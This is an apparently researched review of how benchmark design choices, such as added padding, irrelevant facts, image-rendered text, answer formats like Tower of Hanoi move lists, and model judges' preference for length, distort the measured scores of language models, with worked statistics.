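Average scores mostly hold steady when meaningless text is added before the questions. *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) tested eight models on four benchmarks, with 10,000 tokens of made-up words placed before the questions. GPT-5.5's average moved by no more than 0.9 points on any benchmark, and GPT-5.4's by no more than 2.1. Some other models' averages changed more. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 5.9 points on a test of short factual questions, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 on a test of graduate-level science questions.

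This does not refute the result from the olympiad problems. Zhang and colleagues used less padding, and in their main experiment they turned reasoning off or set it as low as possible, which left little reasoning for the padding to cut short. Rodionov and colleagues did not test GPT-5.5. The evidence supports only the claim that 10,000 tokens of padding barely change the average scores of the best models tested by mid-2026 on these benchmarks. Hard problems that need long reasoning may be an exception.

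A steady average can also hide large changes on individual questions. GPT-5.4 lost only 2.1 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but it lost an average of 26.2 points on the tenth of questions where the padding hurt most. Its scores rose on other questions, which offset part of the loss.

Some of these flips would happen even without padding, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. To estimate how many, Zhang and colleagues collected 20 answers to each question without padding and 20 with it. They then repeatedly drew two sets of answers from the unpadded runs, treated one set as if it had come from padded prompts, and measured the apparent change. That change is noise, so they subtracted it to get the 26.2.

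The affected questions differed from model to model, with an average correlation between models of 0.00 on MMLU-Pro, so a benchmark designer can't fix the problem by deleting a few questions. Step-by-step reasoning helps, though, and reduced GPT-4.1's average change per MMLU-Pro question, in either direction, from 4.3 points to 1.3.

### Irrelevant facts

Research on irrelevant facts began with weaker models. *GSM-SEM* (2026) recounts a 2023 experiment in which Shi and colleagues added plausible but useless sentences to school mathematics problems, and accuracy dropped significantly even for the best models of the time. Later, GSM-Symbolic turned such problems into templates with changeable names and numbers, and its designers also tested the effect of adding irrelevant facts. In *BanglaMATH* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 still lost about 20% on Bangla school problems after the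 researchers added two irrelevant facts, each containing one number.

An irrelevant fact makes a question longer and also gives the solver a number to misuse. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) tests these effects separately, using GSM-Symbolic's templates. One version adds an irrelevant fact that reads like part of the story, another adds filler of the same length containing the same number, and a third adds filler with no digits. The irrelevant facts lowered scores by roughly 10 points, whether the models reasoned step by step or answered directly. The filler with a number lowered scores by 5.2 points when the models reasoned step by step and 6.7 when they answered directly. The filler without digits had no measurable effect.

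An extra sentence therefore lowered scores only if it contained a number, and lowered them most when the number seemed to belong to the problem. This is a reason not to rely on token counts alone to find questions whose reading load distorts the score. If a test were meant to measure how well a model solves a shopkeeper's stock problems, though, the 10-point loss would be a fair part of the result.

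### The same words as an image

Many models accept images as well as text, so researchers can keep the words of a question and change only the medium. *ReadBench* (Clavié and Brand, 2025) did this with nine models from 2024 and 2025. Each question stayed as text, but the passage it referred to, or the answer options, became images of printed pages. On MMLU questions, where only the short answer options became images, the changes in score ranged from a 0.2% gain to a 5.9% loss. On a test that hides simple facts in long passages, every model lost between 7.8% and 20.6%. As with padding, different models did worse on different questions. *TIL* (Clavié and Brand, 2025), a blog post about the results, reports that no question affected more than seven of the nine models.

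*Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that some models suffer these losses because they skip the working when questions are images, rather than because they misread the text. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 93.6% on school mathematics problems as text and 30.7% on images of the same problems. When it copied the text out of each image and solved the problem from the copy in a new prompt, it scored 94.8%, so it could evidently read the images. But its answers across the benchmarks averaged 618 characters when the questions were text and 32 when they were images, because it went straight to an answer. The researchers then trained it to reason about images the way it reasoned about text, without changing the part that processes images, and its score on the images rose to 92.7%.

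As in the Shakespeare experiment, the model reasoned less when given an unusual input. Anyone who runs paired rewrites should record how much the model writes as well as whether its answer is right. If accuracy drops and the reasoning is much shorter, that suggests the model could do better if pushed to reason longer. If the reasoning is of normal length, the drop is more likely to come from misreading or distraction.

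The copying test has its own weakness, because the copying step can itself lower a model's score. GPT-5.2 scored 95.8% on the mathematics problems as text and 96.5% as images, so the images had not lowered its score, yet it scored only 68.2% when it had to copy the problems first. Scores on benchmarks with images of text also depend partly on the font. Sun and colleagues found that the font alone could move accuracy by up to 47 points, with a handwriting font lowering it the most.

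Hua, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *TokenSwap*, replaced single words such as "cards" with pictures of the objects, and all 42 models they tested did worse, by 4.2% to 47.4%. Pictures of the written words caused a much smaller drop, so most of the loss comes from recognising the pictured objects. In a control that bears on length, they added blank white images of the same size to the original text, and accuracy moved by at most 1 point.

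### A result from 300 pairs

Suppose that a model answers 300 pairs with these results:

| | Long version right | Long version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Short version right | 180 | 36 |
| Short version wrong | 12 | 72 |

The model gets 216 short versions right (72%) and 192 long ones (64%). The 252 pairs with the same result in both versions add nothing to the gap between them, which comes entirely from the other 48:

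difference = (36 − 12) / 300 = 0.08, or 8 points.

The standard error, which measures how much this figure would vary from one sample of questions to another, is

√(36 + 12 − (36 − 12)² / 300) / 300 = √46.08 / 300 ≈ 0.0226.

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, or about 4.4 points, and so runs from about 3.6 to 12.4 points.

McNemar's test asks whether the 48 changed pairs could have split this unevenly by chance. If the reading made no difference, about 24 would go each way. The statistic is

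(36 − 12)² / (36 + 12) = 576 / 48 = 12.0.

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a value of 12.0 or more about one time in 1,900. If the pairs are sound, the extra reading almost certainly lowered this model's score.

Pairing makes the result more precise. If the researcher had given the short versions of 300 questions and the long versions of 300 different ones, the same scores of 72% and 64% would have produced an interval from about 0.6 to 15.4 points. But the calculation treats the 300 pairs as independent. If they came from 30 templates with ten sets of numbers each, the uncertainty would be larger.

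McNemar's test also can't detect changes that cancel out. If 24 answers had changed from right to wrong and 24 from wrong to right, the score difference and the test statistic would both be zero, although 16% of the answers had changed. Zhang and colleagues describe this pattern. Giving the model the short version twice shows how many answers change without a rewrite.

The researcher has to compare models to learn whether reading load distorts a ranking. Suppose a second model gets 15 questions right only in the short version and 12 only in the long one, so the long version lowers its score by 1 point. The first model's loss is then 7 points larger, with an interval from about 1.4 to 12.6 if the two models' changes are unrelated. Replacing the long text with the short text would therefore narrow or reverse any lead the second model had.

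### How pairs can mislead

A rewrite may contain a hint. If the short library question asked how many shelves the staff filled "after subtracting the returned books", it would reveal a step of the solution. Scores on the short version would rise, and the gap between the two versions would look like an effect of the extra reading. To check, the researcher can add the same phrase to the long version and see whether the gap disappears.

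The choice of questions can also bias the comparison. Hua and colleagues kept only questions that Gemini 2.0 Flash answered correctly as text, which favours text. They left that model out of their results. When they rebuilt the benchmark with a different model as the filter, the ranking of nine test models did not change. This is good evidence that the ranking is sound, but it doesn't show that the average loss is accurate.

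Unnatural padding can also distort the results, because a model may react to its strangeness rather than its length. In one example from Rodionov and colleagues, Qwen3-32B briefly raised the possibility that a mathematics problem came from *Coriolanus*, the play that preceded it. They therefore repeated the test on two models with mathematical proofs instead of Shakespeare, and the scores were within half a point of the earlier ones. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) tests four kinds of padding, placed before or after the questions. Most of the padding had little effect on most models' scores, but English text greatly lowered a few models' scores on a non-English test, which a study using only one kind of padding could have missed.

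Memorised questions can push the result in either direction. If the long version is the published one, a model may recall the answer without doing the reading, which hides any drop in score the extra reading would cause. If the short version is the published one, rewriting it may prevent recall, and the resulting drop then looks as if the extra reading caused it. Padding leaves the published wording intact, so memory can help in both versions, which may be part of why padding changes the averages so little. The best protection is to write new questions, or at least to change the numbers in both versions so that neither has a published answer.

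## Testing whether the required answer changes the score

A researcher can also keep the reading fixed and change what the model has to produce. The library story might end with any of these instructions:

| Answer form | Instruction after the story | What it demands besides the arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | Choose A (8), B (9), C (10) or D (12) | Almost nothing, and a blind guess is right a quarter of the time |
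| Short answer | Give only the number | Writing the number in a form the grader accepts |
| Full list | List every shelf with the number of books on it | Nine correct entries |
| Program | Write a function that finds the number of shelves for any delivery | A programming language and a general method |

Nine entries are easy to write. A delivery that filled 900 shelves would need much the same arithmetic, but a single mistake in the list would make the whole answer wrong.

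The controls for reading load still apply, and the limit on reasoning matters even more here. If the letter version makes the model answer immediately and the program version lets it think first, the extra thinking could explain any difference in scores. Every version should allow the same reasoning and restrict only the form of the final answer.

### Guessing and help from the options

Suppose that a model gets 64 of 100 four-option questions right. If it knows some answers and guesses blindly at the rest, three-quarters of its guesses are wrong. Its 36 wrong answers therefore imply 48 guesses, of which 12 were lucky, and it knew the other 52 answers. The usual correction for guessing does this in one step:

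known = right − wrong / (options − 1) = 64 − 36/3 = 52.

If the same model scored 45% when it had to write the answers itself, the raw gap between the two forms would be 19 points. Luck would account for 12 of those points, leaving 7 that need another explanation.

One such explanation is that the answer options give the model information. A model that estimates "about nine or ten shelves" can reject 8 and 12 without finishing the sum. Suppose a model knows 40 of 100 answers and can rule out two wrong options on each of the other 60. It gets 30 of those right by guessing and scores 70, which the correction for guessing lowers only to 60. A model can also work backwards by testing each option against the story, or pick up clues from how the options are written. Such clues are a serious problem in some biosecurity tests.

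Answer options can also lower a score if one of them matches a common mistake. One question used by Hu and Frank says that a chair and a coat cost $13 together and that the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but a common mistake is to subtract $10 from $13 and answer $3. If those are the only two options, a model that always makes this mistake scores 0%, while random guessing would average 50%.

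### Do weaker models lose more?

Earlier research had found that language models' scores depend on how a question is asked. Hu and Frank tested whether the way of asking lowers weaker models' scores more than stronger models' scores, which most of that research had not examined. They used 13 open base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. The models came from five families (Pythia, OLMo, Gemma, Llama-2 and Mistral) and had 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, the internal numbers set during training.

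One comparison used number puzzles and trick questions like the one about the coat. The models either wrote the answer or made a "forced choice", in which the researchers calculated the probability each model assigned to each candidate answer and took the most probable one. The prompt did not list the candidates.

The other comparison concerned knowledge of language. The researchers tested grammar in two ways. They checked whether a model gave "Rachelle had bought that chair" a higher probability than "Rachelle had bought that chairs", and they asked it which sentence was more correct and scored its answer of "1" or "2". For word prediction, they measured the probability of a passage's last word, both directly and after asking the model what word came next.

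The gap between the easier and harder methods shrank as models grew on three of the four tasks. The p-values, which show how often chance alone would produce a trend at least that strong, were 0.009 for the number puzzles, 0.046 for grammar and 0.005 for word prediction. The trend for the trick questions was not statistically significant, and in the Pythia family the gap stayed about the same on both reasoning tasks. The researchers also tested OLMo 7B on the number puzzles and word prediction at ten stages of its training, and its abilities appeared earlier with the easier methods.

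Guessing complicates the result for the number puzzles. The researchers calculated the gap as a difference in the log odds of raw accuracy, ln(p / (1 − p)). Suppose a weak model knows 10% of the answers, a strong one knows 70%, and having to write the answer makes the task no harder for either. With four options, guessing raises their scores to 32.5% and 77.5%. The gap is then 1.47 for the weak model and 0.39 for the strong one, so it shrinks with ability even though there is no side demand.

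The grammar and word-prediction results do not have this problem. Blind guessing gets 50% with either grammar method, and the word-prediction test compares probabilities for the same word, so these two tasks are better evidence that side demands hurt weaker models more. The Pythia and OLMo models did little better than chance when they had to answer "1" or "2", so a tester using only that form would have missed their grammatical ability.

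By contrast, West and colleagues found in a 2024 study that models did better at producing answers than at choosing them in multiple-choice questions, across a range of models and tasks. Hu and Frank, who cite the study, suggest that this is because West's team had deliberately made the wrong options hard to reject. If so, neither format is always easier, and a researcher has to give the same questions in both formats to learn which is easier on a particular benchmark.

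### The Tower of Hanoi

The best-known dispute over answer form for models that reason at length before answering is about the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks, the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The same method works for any number of disks: move all but the largest to the spare peg, move the largest, then move the others on top of it.

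A puzzle with N disks needs at least 2^N − 1 moves, which is 255 for eight disks and 1,023 for ten. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes the ten-disk puzzle with probability

0.999^1023 ≈ 0.36.

This is the same amalgamation as in the ten sums, on a much larger scale. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same assumption to calculate the length of task a model can complete half the time. That length is about 693 moves at 99.9% accuracy per move and about 6,931 at 99.99%. A model whose accuracy per move improves by less than 0.1 percentage points can therefore go from failing most ten-disk puzzles to solving most of them.

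*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), a paper from Apple, tested reasoning models on this puzzle and three others. The researchers increased the size of each puzzle in steps and gave each model 25 attempts at each size. The models, which included o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had to list every move, and a program checked the list. Any legal solution to the Hanoi puzzle counted, even if it was longer than necessary.

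Every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond some puzzle size. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. As the puzzles approached the size at which a model failed, the model wrote less reasoning, although it had plenty of its token allowance left. When the researchers put the solution method in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it, the models still failed at about the same size. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked reasoning abilities that carry over to harder problems.

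### The comment that asked for a program

In a reply that soon spread widely online, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) argued that the experiment had confused models' ability to reason with their ability to write out the answer. Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, wrote most of the reply.

Lawsen's most interesting test changed the form of the answer by asking models for a short program that would print the solution to the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 32,767 moves. Lawsen reported "very high accuracy" with answers of under 5,000 tokens. The evidence is weak because Lawsen ran too few trials for a reliable estimate and gave no exact scores. Lawsen also reported testing "the same models", but only one of the four listed, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, appears in the Apple experiments.

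An early version of the comment wrongly assumed that models had to write out the full list of moves again at every step, which would have taken them past the 64,000-token limit at around the puzzle size where they failed. Readers pointed out that the models wrote the list only once. At about 10 tokens per move, eight disks need roughly 2,550 tokens and twelve need about 41,000, both well within the limit. The corrected version argues instead that models stop before reaching the limit, and cites one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". That may explain some failures on large puzzles, but it seems a weaker explanation for failures at eight disks, which need only 255 moves.

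It also objected, correctly, that the Apple researchers had counted models' answers to unsolvable River Crossing puzzles as failures. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three.

The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Lawsen later called the comment a joke full of errors. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes Lawsen as saying that he had intended "obvious satire" and found that people took it for real research. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, used the admission against AI enthusiasts who had treated the comment as a refutation. But the admission doesn't settle whether each objection is right. The impossible puzzles still have no solution, and anyone can repeat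 the test in which the model answers with a program.

### The Apple researchers' reply

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They pointed out that most models had already failed River Crossing with three pairs, which has an 11-move solution.

They replied to the objection about token limits that the models made their first mistake long before reaching the limit. The first mistake typically came within about the first 100 moves with ten disks, and around move 40 with eight. This answers the objection, but it does not show that the models failed to understand the puzzle. A model that got each move right 99% of the time would make its first mistake at move 100 on average, and would finish an eight-disk puzzle only 8% of the time.

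Another of their findings is harder to explain with a constant error rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past move 100 with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. If every move were equally reliable, the number of disks shouldn't affect where the first mistake comes. The model seems to have made individual moves less reliably on the larger puzzle, perhaps partly because it reasoned less about them.

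The researchers also tested whether randomness caused the collapse. Models normally choose each token partly at random, so a long answer has many chances for an unlucky choice. With this randomness on, DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and failed at nine disks. It failed at eight when the randomness was turned off, so random choices had not caused the collapse.

The researchers replied that standard solutions to these puzzles are probably in the models' training data, so asking for a program may show only that the model remembers a textbook example. They compared this to a mathematics exam, where the teacher already has the answer and wants to see the student's working. This is a good objection to the 15-disk test, but it does not explain why a model that can state the correct method cannot carry it out.

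### One piece at a time

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve the Tower of Hanoi when asked for only a few moves at a time. Each prompt gave the current position, and the researchers ran ten trials for each puzzle size. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks, which suggests that long answers were not the whole problem. Each answer was short, but the model still had to get a long series of moves right.

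The researchers also had two copies of the model take turns, and the pair began to struggle at just four disks. In most trials they made legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal. They kept writing a lot of reasoning as they failed, so giving up early cannot explain every failure.

In River Crossing, by contrast, Gemini reliably handled 100 pairs with a boat for four, which took up to 200 moves, when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles. This version has a simple solution in which one pair stays in the boat and ferries the others across, one pair at a time. The hardest puzzles had only four or five pairs and a boat for three. A long list of moves is therefore not enough to make a model fail, and a short solution can be hard to find.

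In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) had models solve the Tower of Hanoi one move at a time, using software that showed the new position after each move and blocked illegal moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 started failing with fewer disks than when they wrote the whole solution at once. They often went in circles. With eight disks, they repeated an earlier sequence about 40% of the time when they returned to a position. Errors in keeping track of the disks cannot explain the failures, since the software did this for the models. But the researchers ran each test only once and used both models without extended reasoning, so the results provide little evidence about reasoning models.

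Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, asked for one move at a time, each in a fresh prompt containing only the solution method and the current position. This generally worked better than asking for the whole solution at once. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on every move. Supplying the method had not helped the models in the Apple test, and splitting the answer had not fixed Gemini's failures, but doing both helped here. The three studies used different models, so this comparison is only suggestive.

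Sampling several answers for each move and keeping the most common one reduces errors further. If a model is wrong 8% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of three answers is wrong only 1.8% of the time. But on a move the model gets wrong 60% of the time, the majority is wrong 65% of the time.

Pushkin and Abbé found moves like that in Checkers Jumping, where two blocks of checkers swap places along a line. Most moves caused almost no errors, but o4-mini got a few wrong more than half the time on boards with 12 or more checkers on each side. The hard moves were largely different for each model. When repeated answers disagreed, asking for eight moves at once gave the model a chance to notice that a move led nowhere. With 11 checkers on each side, o4-mini solved 14% of the puzzles when it gave one move at a time, the shortest form of answer. It solved 76% with voting and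 100% when it also looked ahead.

### Why a gradual process can look like a collapse

If errors were independent, accuracy would decline gradually, but the Apple researchers saw a sharp drop. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) propose that a model makes small errors in how much attention it gives to each earlier token. On repetitive tasks these errors tend to push in the same direction, so they add up as the task gets longer, and the model produces a wrong token once the total passes a threshold. This would explain the sharp drop without a breakdown in reasoning.

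Their formula has two adjustable numbers: r, the rate of these small errors, and q, roughly the number of wrong answers that compete with the right one. When q is 2, it simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r × length²)).

The table compares this with independent errors for an invented model that solves the eight-disk puzzle half the time.

| Disks | Moves | Accuracy if errors are independent | Accuracy by Raju and Netrapalli's formula |
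|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 71% | 94% |
| 8 | 255 | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | 511 | 25% | 16% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 6% | 4% |

By their formula, accuracy falls from 94% to 16% when the puzzle grows by two disks. On a chart, this would look much like a collapse, although nothing special happens inside the model at eight disks.

Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula on eight repetitive tasks, including the Tower of Hanoi, with about 200,000 prompts and three models. The formula fitted most results well but failed completely on one task. The independent-error formula did not fit most results well, so the 36% figure for ten disks is only a rough illustration. A version of Raju and Netrapalli's formula in which the small errors partly cancel out fitted about as well as the original, so the results support the general idea of accumulating errors more strongly than any particular account of how they accumulate.

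### Which claims survive

The Apple paper's central measurement remains valid. The reasoning models it tested in 2025 could not reliably write out the solution to a Tower of Hanoi with more than about eight disks, and token limits did not cause the failures. The River Crossing result doesn't generalise, since Gemini 2.5 Pro easily solved most of the solvable versions.

The broader conclusion about reasoning is much weaker. A model can know the method and still make a mistake somewhere in 255 moves, and the high accuracy on single moves suggests that this happens often. But such mistakes cannot explain every failure. Some models went in circles even when they could see the position, which looks more like poor planning. The newest model in these studies is GPT-5.2, which Pushkin and Abbé ran at low reasoning effort, so the number of disks at which models failed is weak evidence about the best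 models now.

The comment's objection about impossible puzzles holds up, but its argument about token limits does not. Its test using a program as the answer raises a fair question about which ability the researchers wanted to measure. Lawrence Chan of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, argued in an essay described by The Decoder that a model with a simple tool for running code can solve these puzzles, and that people should judge the whole system they use. If the real task allows code, Chan is right and a program is the better form of answer. A tester could reduce the role of memory by adding an unusual rule, so that no textbook program fits.

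In other work, such as the bookkeeping mentioned earlier, carrying out the steps is the target ability. Pushkin and Abbé give as examples restructuring a program, using a series of tools, and translating a proof into formal language, where the plan may be obvious and the hard part is completing every step correctly. For such tasks, a model's score on the full list is the right one to report, provided the test lets the model check and correct its work as it could on the job.

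### Strict output formats

A grader may also require a particular layout, such as a single digit or a list in square brackets. The grammar test shows that such a rule can hide what small base models know. A layout rule may also explain Claude's below-chance score in the padding experiments.

The puzzle experiments suggest that stronger models can cope with strict layouts. Pushkin and Abbé required the same layout for every move in Checkers Jumping, but errors were concentrated on a few moves. They would have been common throughout if the layout had been the main obstacle. Gemini also wrote out correct lists of up to 200 river crossings. Neither study compared strict and free layouts directly, so the format may still lower scores slightly.

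Instructions can also require more than the grader checks. The Apple prompt for Blocks World, a puzzle about restacking blocks, required the fewest possible moves, but Lawsen points out that the checking program accepted any valid solution. Finding the shortest solution can be far harder than finding a valid one, so a model that followed the instruction might have done extra work for no credit.

Shojaee and colleagues excluded badly formatted answers from their analysis. This keeps formatting errors from counting as reasoning errors, but it can bias the scores if models break the format more often on hard puzzles. A safer method is to keep every answer and grade it twice, once by the strict rule and once by whether a reader can find the right answer in it. If a model scores 71% by the strict rule and 83% by the lenient one, the format requirement lowers its score by 12 points. That loss should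 count if another program has to read the output, but otherwise it comes from a side demand of the test.

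## Testing whether graders reward length

A program can check an answer that is a number or a list of moves, but an essay, a diagnosis or a laboratory procedure can be correct in many different wordings, so someone has to read and grade it. Researchers increasingly use a model judge, a language model that grades other models' answers. If the judge gives more credit to a longer answer with the same content, the benchmark partly measures how much a model writes, and wordy models score too high.

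### Two ways to grade a long answer

In rubric grading, the judge reads one answer and awards points from a list. The long library question requires a short explanation, so its rubric might list one point each for the 288 books unpacked, the 270 left after the returns and the nine shelves. In comparison grading, the judge reads two or more answers and picks the best or ranks them.

Comparing two answers requires no list of points, but it leaves the judge to decide what matters, and judges do this unreliably. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang et al., 2025) found that even the best judges tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, had inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. When judges wrote their own criteria before comparing, swapping the order of the two answers changed their verdicts 16.1% less often.

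A longer answer can score higher without being better, whether the judge compares two answers or grades each against a rubric. The judge may treat length as a sign of thoroughness when comparing answers or when applying a vague criterion such as "completeness". An exact rubric can also favor length, because an answer that lists six possible diagnoses is more likely to include the right one than an answer that gives only one. Unless the rubric deducts points for wrong diagnoses, the longer answer has an advantage even with a perfectly fair judge.

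### Answers with added filler

The most direct test is to lengthen an answer without adding content and see whether graders prefer it. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) did this with 50 pairs of answers. For each pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a base answer and an expanded version that was supposed to elaborate without adding facts. The base answers averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178. Five judges saw both versions and could choose either or call a tie. Soumik measured each judge's preference for length as the share of pairs in which it chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one.

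In another 25 pairs, Soumik cut full answers from about 485 words to about 182. The longer versions were more complete, so a good judge should choose them.

| Judge | Preference for the longer answer when it adds no facts | Full answer chosen over the cut one |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% |
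| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% |

With 50 pairs, the standard error of a preference score is at most about 0.14, so Llama and Gemini Pro clearly favoured length and Gemini Flash probably did. The scores for GPT-4o and Claude are indistinguishable from zero. These two judges were not simply ignoring the content, because they almost always detected when something was missing from the cut answers.

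In 16 of the 50 filler pairs, the "expanded" version came out shorter than the base answer. Soumik sensibly scored these pairs by actual length, but they don't test how graders respond to padding. Soumik ran the experiments between April and June 2025, so the results are weak evidence of which current models favour length.

The preference for length rose for four of the five judges under a more elaborate grading prompt, and GPT-4o's went from −0.04 to +0.28. The prompt told the judges to reason step by step and score five general criteria, including completeness, and each pair was shown in both orders. The same prompt raised Claude's agreement with human verdicts on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, from 58.0% to 69.5%, so better agreement with people doesn't show that a judge ignores length.

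Formatting also had a large effect. When Soumik gave the judges the same content as plain prose and with headings and lists, four of the five favoured the formatted version, by 0.40 to 0.76. Two human readers chose the formatted version 57% of the time on a sample of 30 pairs, compared with 73% to 97% for those four judges. If longer answers also tend to have more headings and lists, judges that seem to reward length may partly be rewarding formatting.

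### Longer answers and higher ranks

Newer judges also rank longer answers higher, although nobody has shown that length is the reason. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 clinical questions from American doctors. Each model then scored all eight answers to every question from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical usefulness, source quality, ease of checking and completeness, and ranked them from best to worst.

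Answers twice as long ranked 1.31 places better and scored 0.59 higher on the rubric. The researchers compared answers to the same question graded by the same judge and controlled for which model wrote each one, so the result isn't merely due to better models writing more. In simulated consultations with patients, doubling the length was associated with a rank 1.66 to 3.00 places better, depending on how much of the conversation the judge saw.

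The size of the rubric effect is unclear because the results table gives the 0.59 without its scale. The effect is about 12% of the scale if the figure refers to the 5-point average, or about 2% if it refers to the 25-point total.

More seriously, the researchers did not change the length of any answer. Completeness was one of their criteria, and longer answers to clinical questions are often more complete. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so there were no independent marks to check whether the longer ones deserved their higher ranks.

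### A correlation that disappears between writers

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, shows why such a correlation can mislead. Lin had GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 answer 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations at three levels of reasoning effort, which produced six sets of answers. The same six combinations of model and effort then each graded every set three times against a rubric.

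Among answers to the same question, longer ones tended to score higher. The median rank correlation between length and score was between 0.60 and 0.74 for every judge, where 1 would be a perfect match in order. Yet Sonnet's answers averaged about 520 characters and Luna's about 230, and their average scores were almost equal, at 0.875 and 0.868. At the highest effort, Luna's shorter answers scored 0.055 higher than Sonnet's.

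Both results can be true, as an invented example shows. Two writers each answer a question three times, and the rubric gives a quarter of the marks for each of four facts.

| | Terse writer: length | Terse writer: score | Wordy writer: length | Wordy writer: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt with two facts | 200 | 0.50 | 460 | 0.50 |
| Attempt with three facts | 230 | 0.75 | 530 | 0.75 |
| Attempt with four facts | 260 | 1.00 | 600 | 1.00 |
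| Average | 230 | 0.75 | 530 | 0.75 |

Each writer's longer attempts contain more facts and earn more marks, so the rank correlation between length and marks across all six answers is 0.48. But the wordy writer uses 2.3 times as many characters to give the same facts and earns no extra marks for the added length. According to Lin, length indicates completeness among answers to one question, but stops doing so when the writers have different styles. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

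The explanation is plausible, but equal averages do not prove that the judges ignored length. If the wordy writer's answers deserved 0.65 on average and the judges added 0.10 for length, the averages would still be equal. No human graded Lin's answers, so the study cannot rule out a length bonus that made up for weaker content.

Rank correlations also show which answer won but not by how much. Lin's median would be positive even if Sonnet's longer answers won narrowly on most questions and lost heavily on a few. Adding filler to the same answers and grading them again would show whether the judges gave higher scores for length.

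Lin's reversal weakens the case that the 1.31 places in the clinical study reflect bias. Ansari and colleagues also compared answers to the same question, and the longer ones may have ranked higher because they contained more content.

### Rubrics that credit named facts

The results may differ partly because the judges were given different grading information. Lin's rubrics included the official answer where the examiners had published one, whereas Soumik's and Ansari's judges had only general criteria or none. The studies also used different subjects, models and answer lengths, so comparing them cannot establish the cause.

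Lin tested which part of a rubric matters by having the judges grade 12 of the questions again with less guidance. Lin measured reliability, the share of the differences in scores that comes from the answers rather than from the judges. Removing the detailed criteria but keeping the official answers barely changed reliability, from 0.88 to 0.89. Removing the official answers as well lowered reliability to 0.63 and raised scores by 0.074.

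The judges could still separate good answers from bad ones on a mathematics question, presumably because they could solve it themselves. On questions they could check only against the official answer, the spread between writers shrank to about a third. These results measure reliability rather than the effect of length, but a judge that cannot check an answer has more reason to rely on how thorough it looks.

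A rubric can prevent some of this by crediting each required fact once, however often the answer repeats it, and by penalising false claims. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes Med Evidence Bench, a Chinese-language benchmark that does much of this. Physicians wrote its criteria so that no medical claim earned points twice in one question. An answer with any of the listed safety-critical errors gets no points for that question, so listing every possibility is risky.

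This method suits answers that can be split into separate facts. It helped little with Lin's essays, where the six writers' scores stayed within 0.04 of one another whatever guidance the judges had. Either the essays were equally good or the judges could not tell them apart. Long-form biosecurity questions need rubrics too, but most of Lin's answers were far shorter than a full laboratory procedure, so they provide little evidence about grading one.

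### Length control

Researchers can adjust scores afterwards if the judge may have favoured longer answers. An early example is the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. Dubois and colleagues added this version in 2024. It uses a regression to estimate how often the model would win if both sets of answers were equally long.

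A simple version for rubric scores is

adjusted score = raw score − b × log₂(L / L₀),

where L is the answer's length, L₀ is a reference length and b is the gain that the researcher attributes to each doubling of length. For an answer with a raw score of 0.62 and a length of 2,400 characters, with L₀ = 1,200 and b = 0.05, the result is

0.62 − 0.05 × log₂(2,400 / 1,200) = 0.62 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.57.

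An answer of 600 characters would gain 0.05, and one of 4,800 would lose 0.10. Because of the logarithm, each doubling subtracts the same amount, whether from 1,200 to 2,400 characters or from 2,400 to 4,800. The unit of length doesn't matter as long as L and L₀ use the same one.

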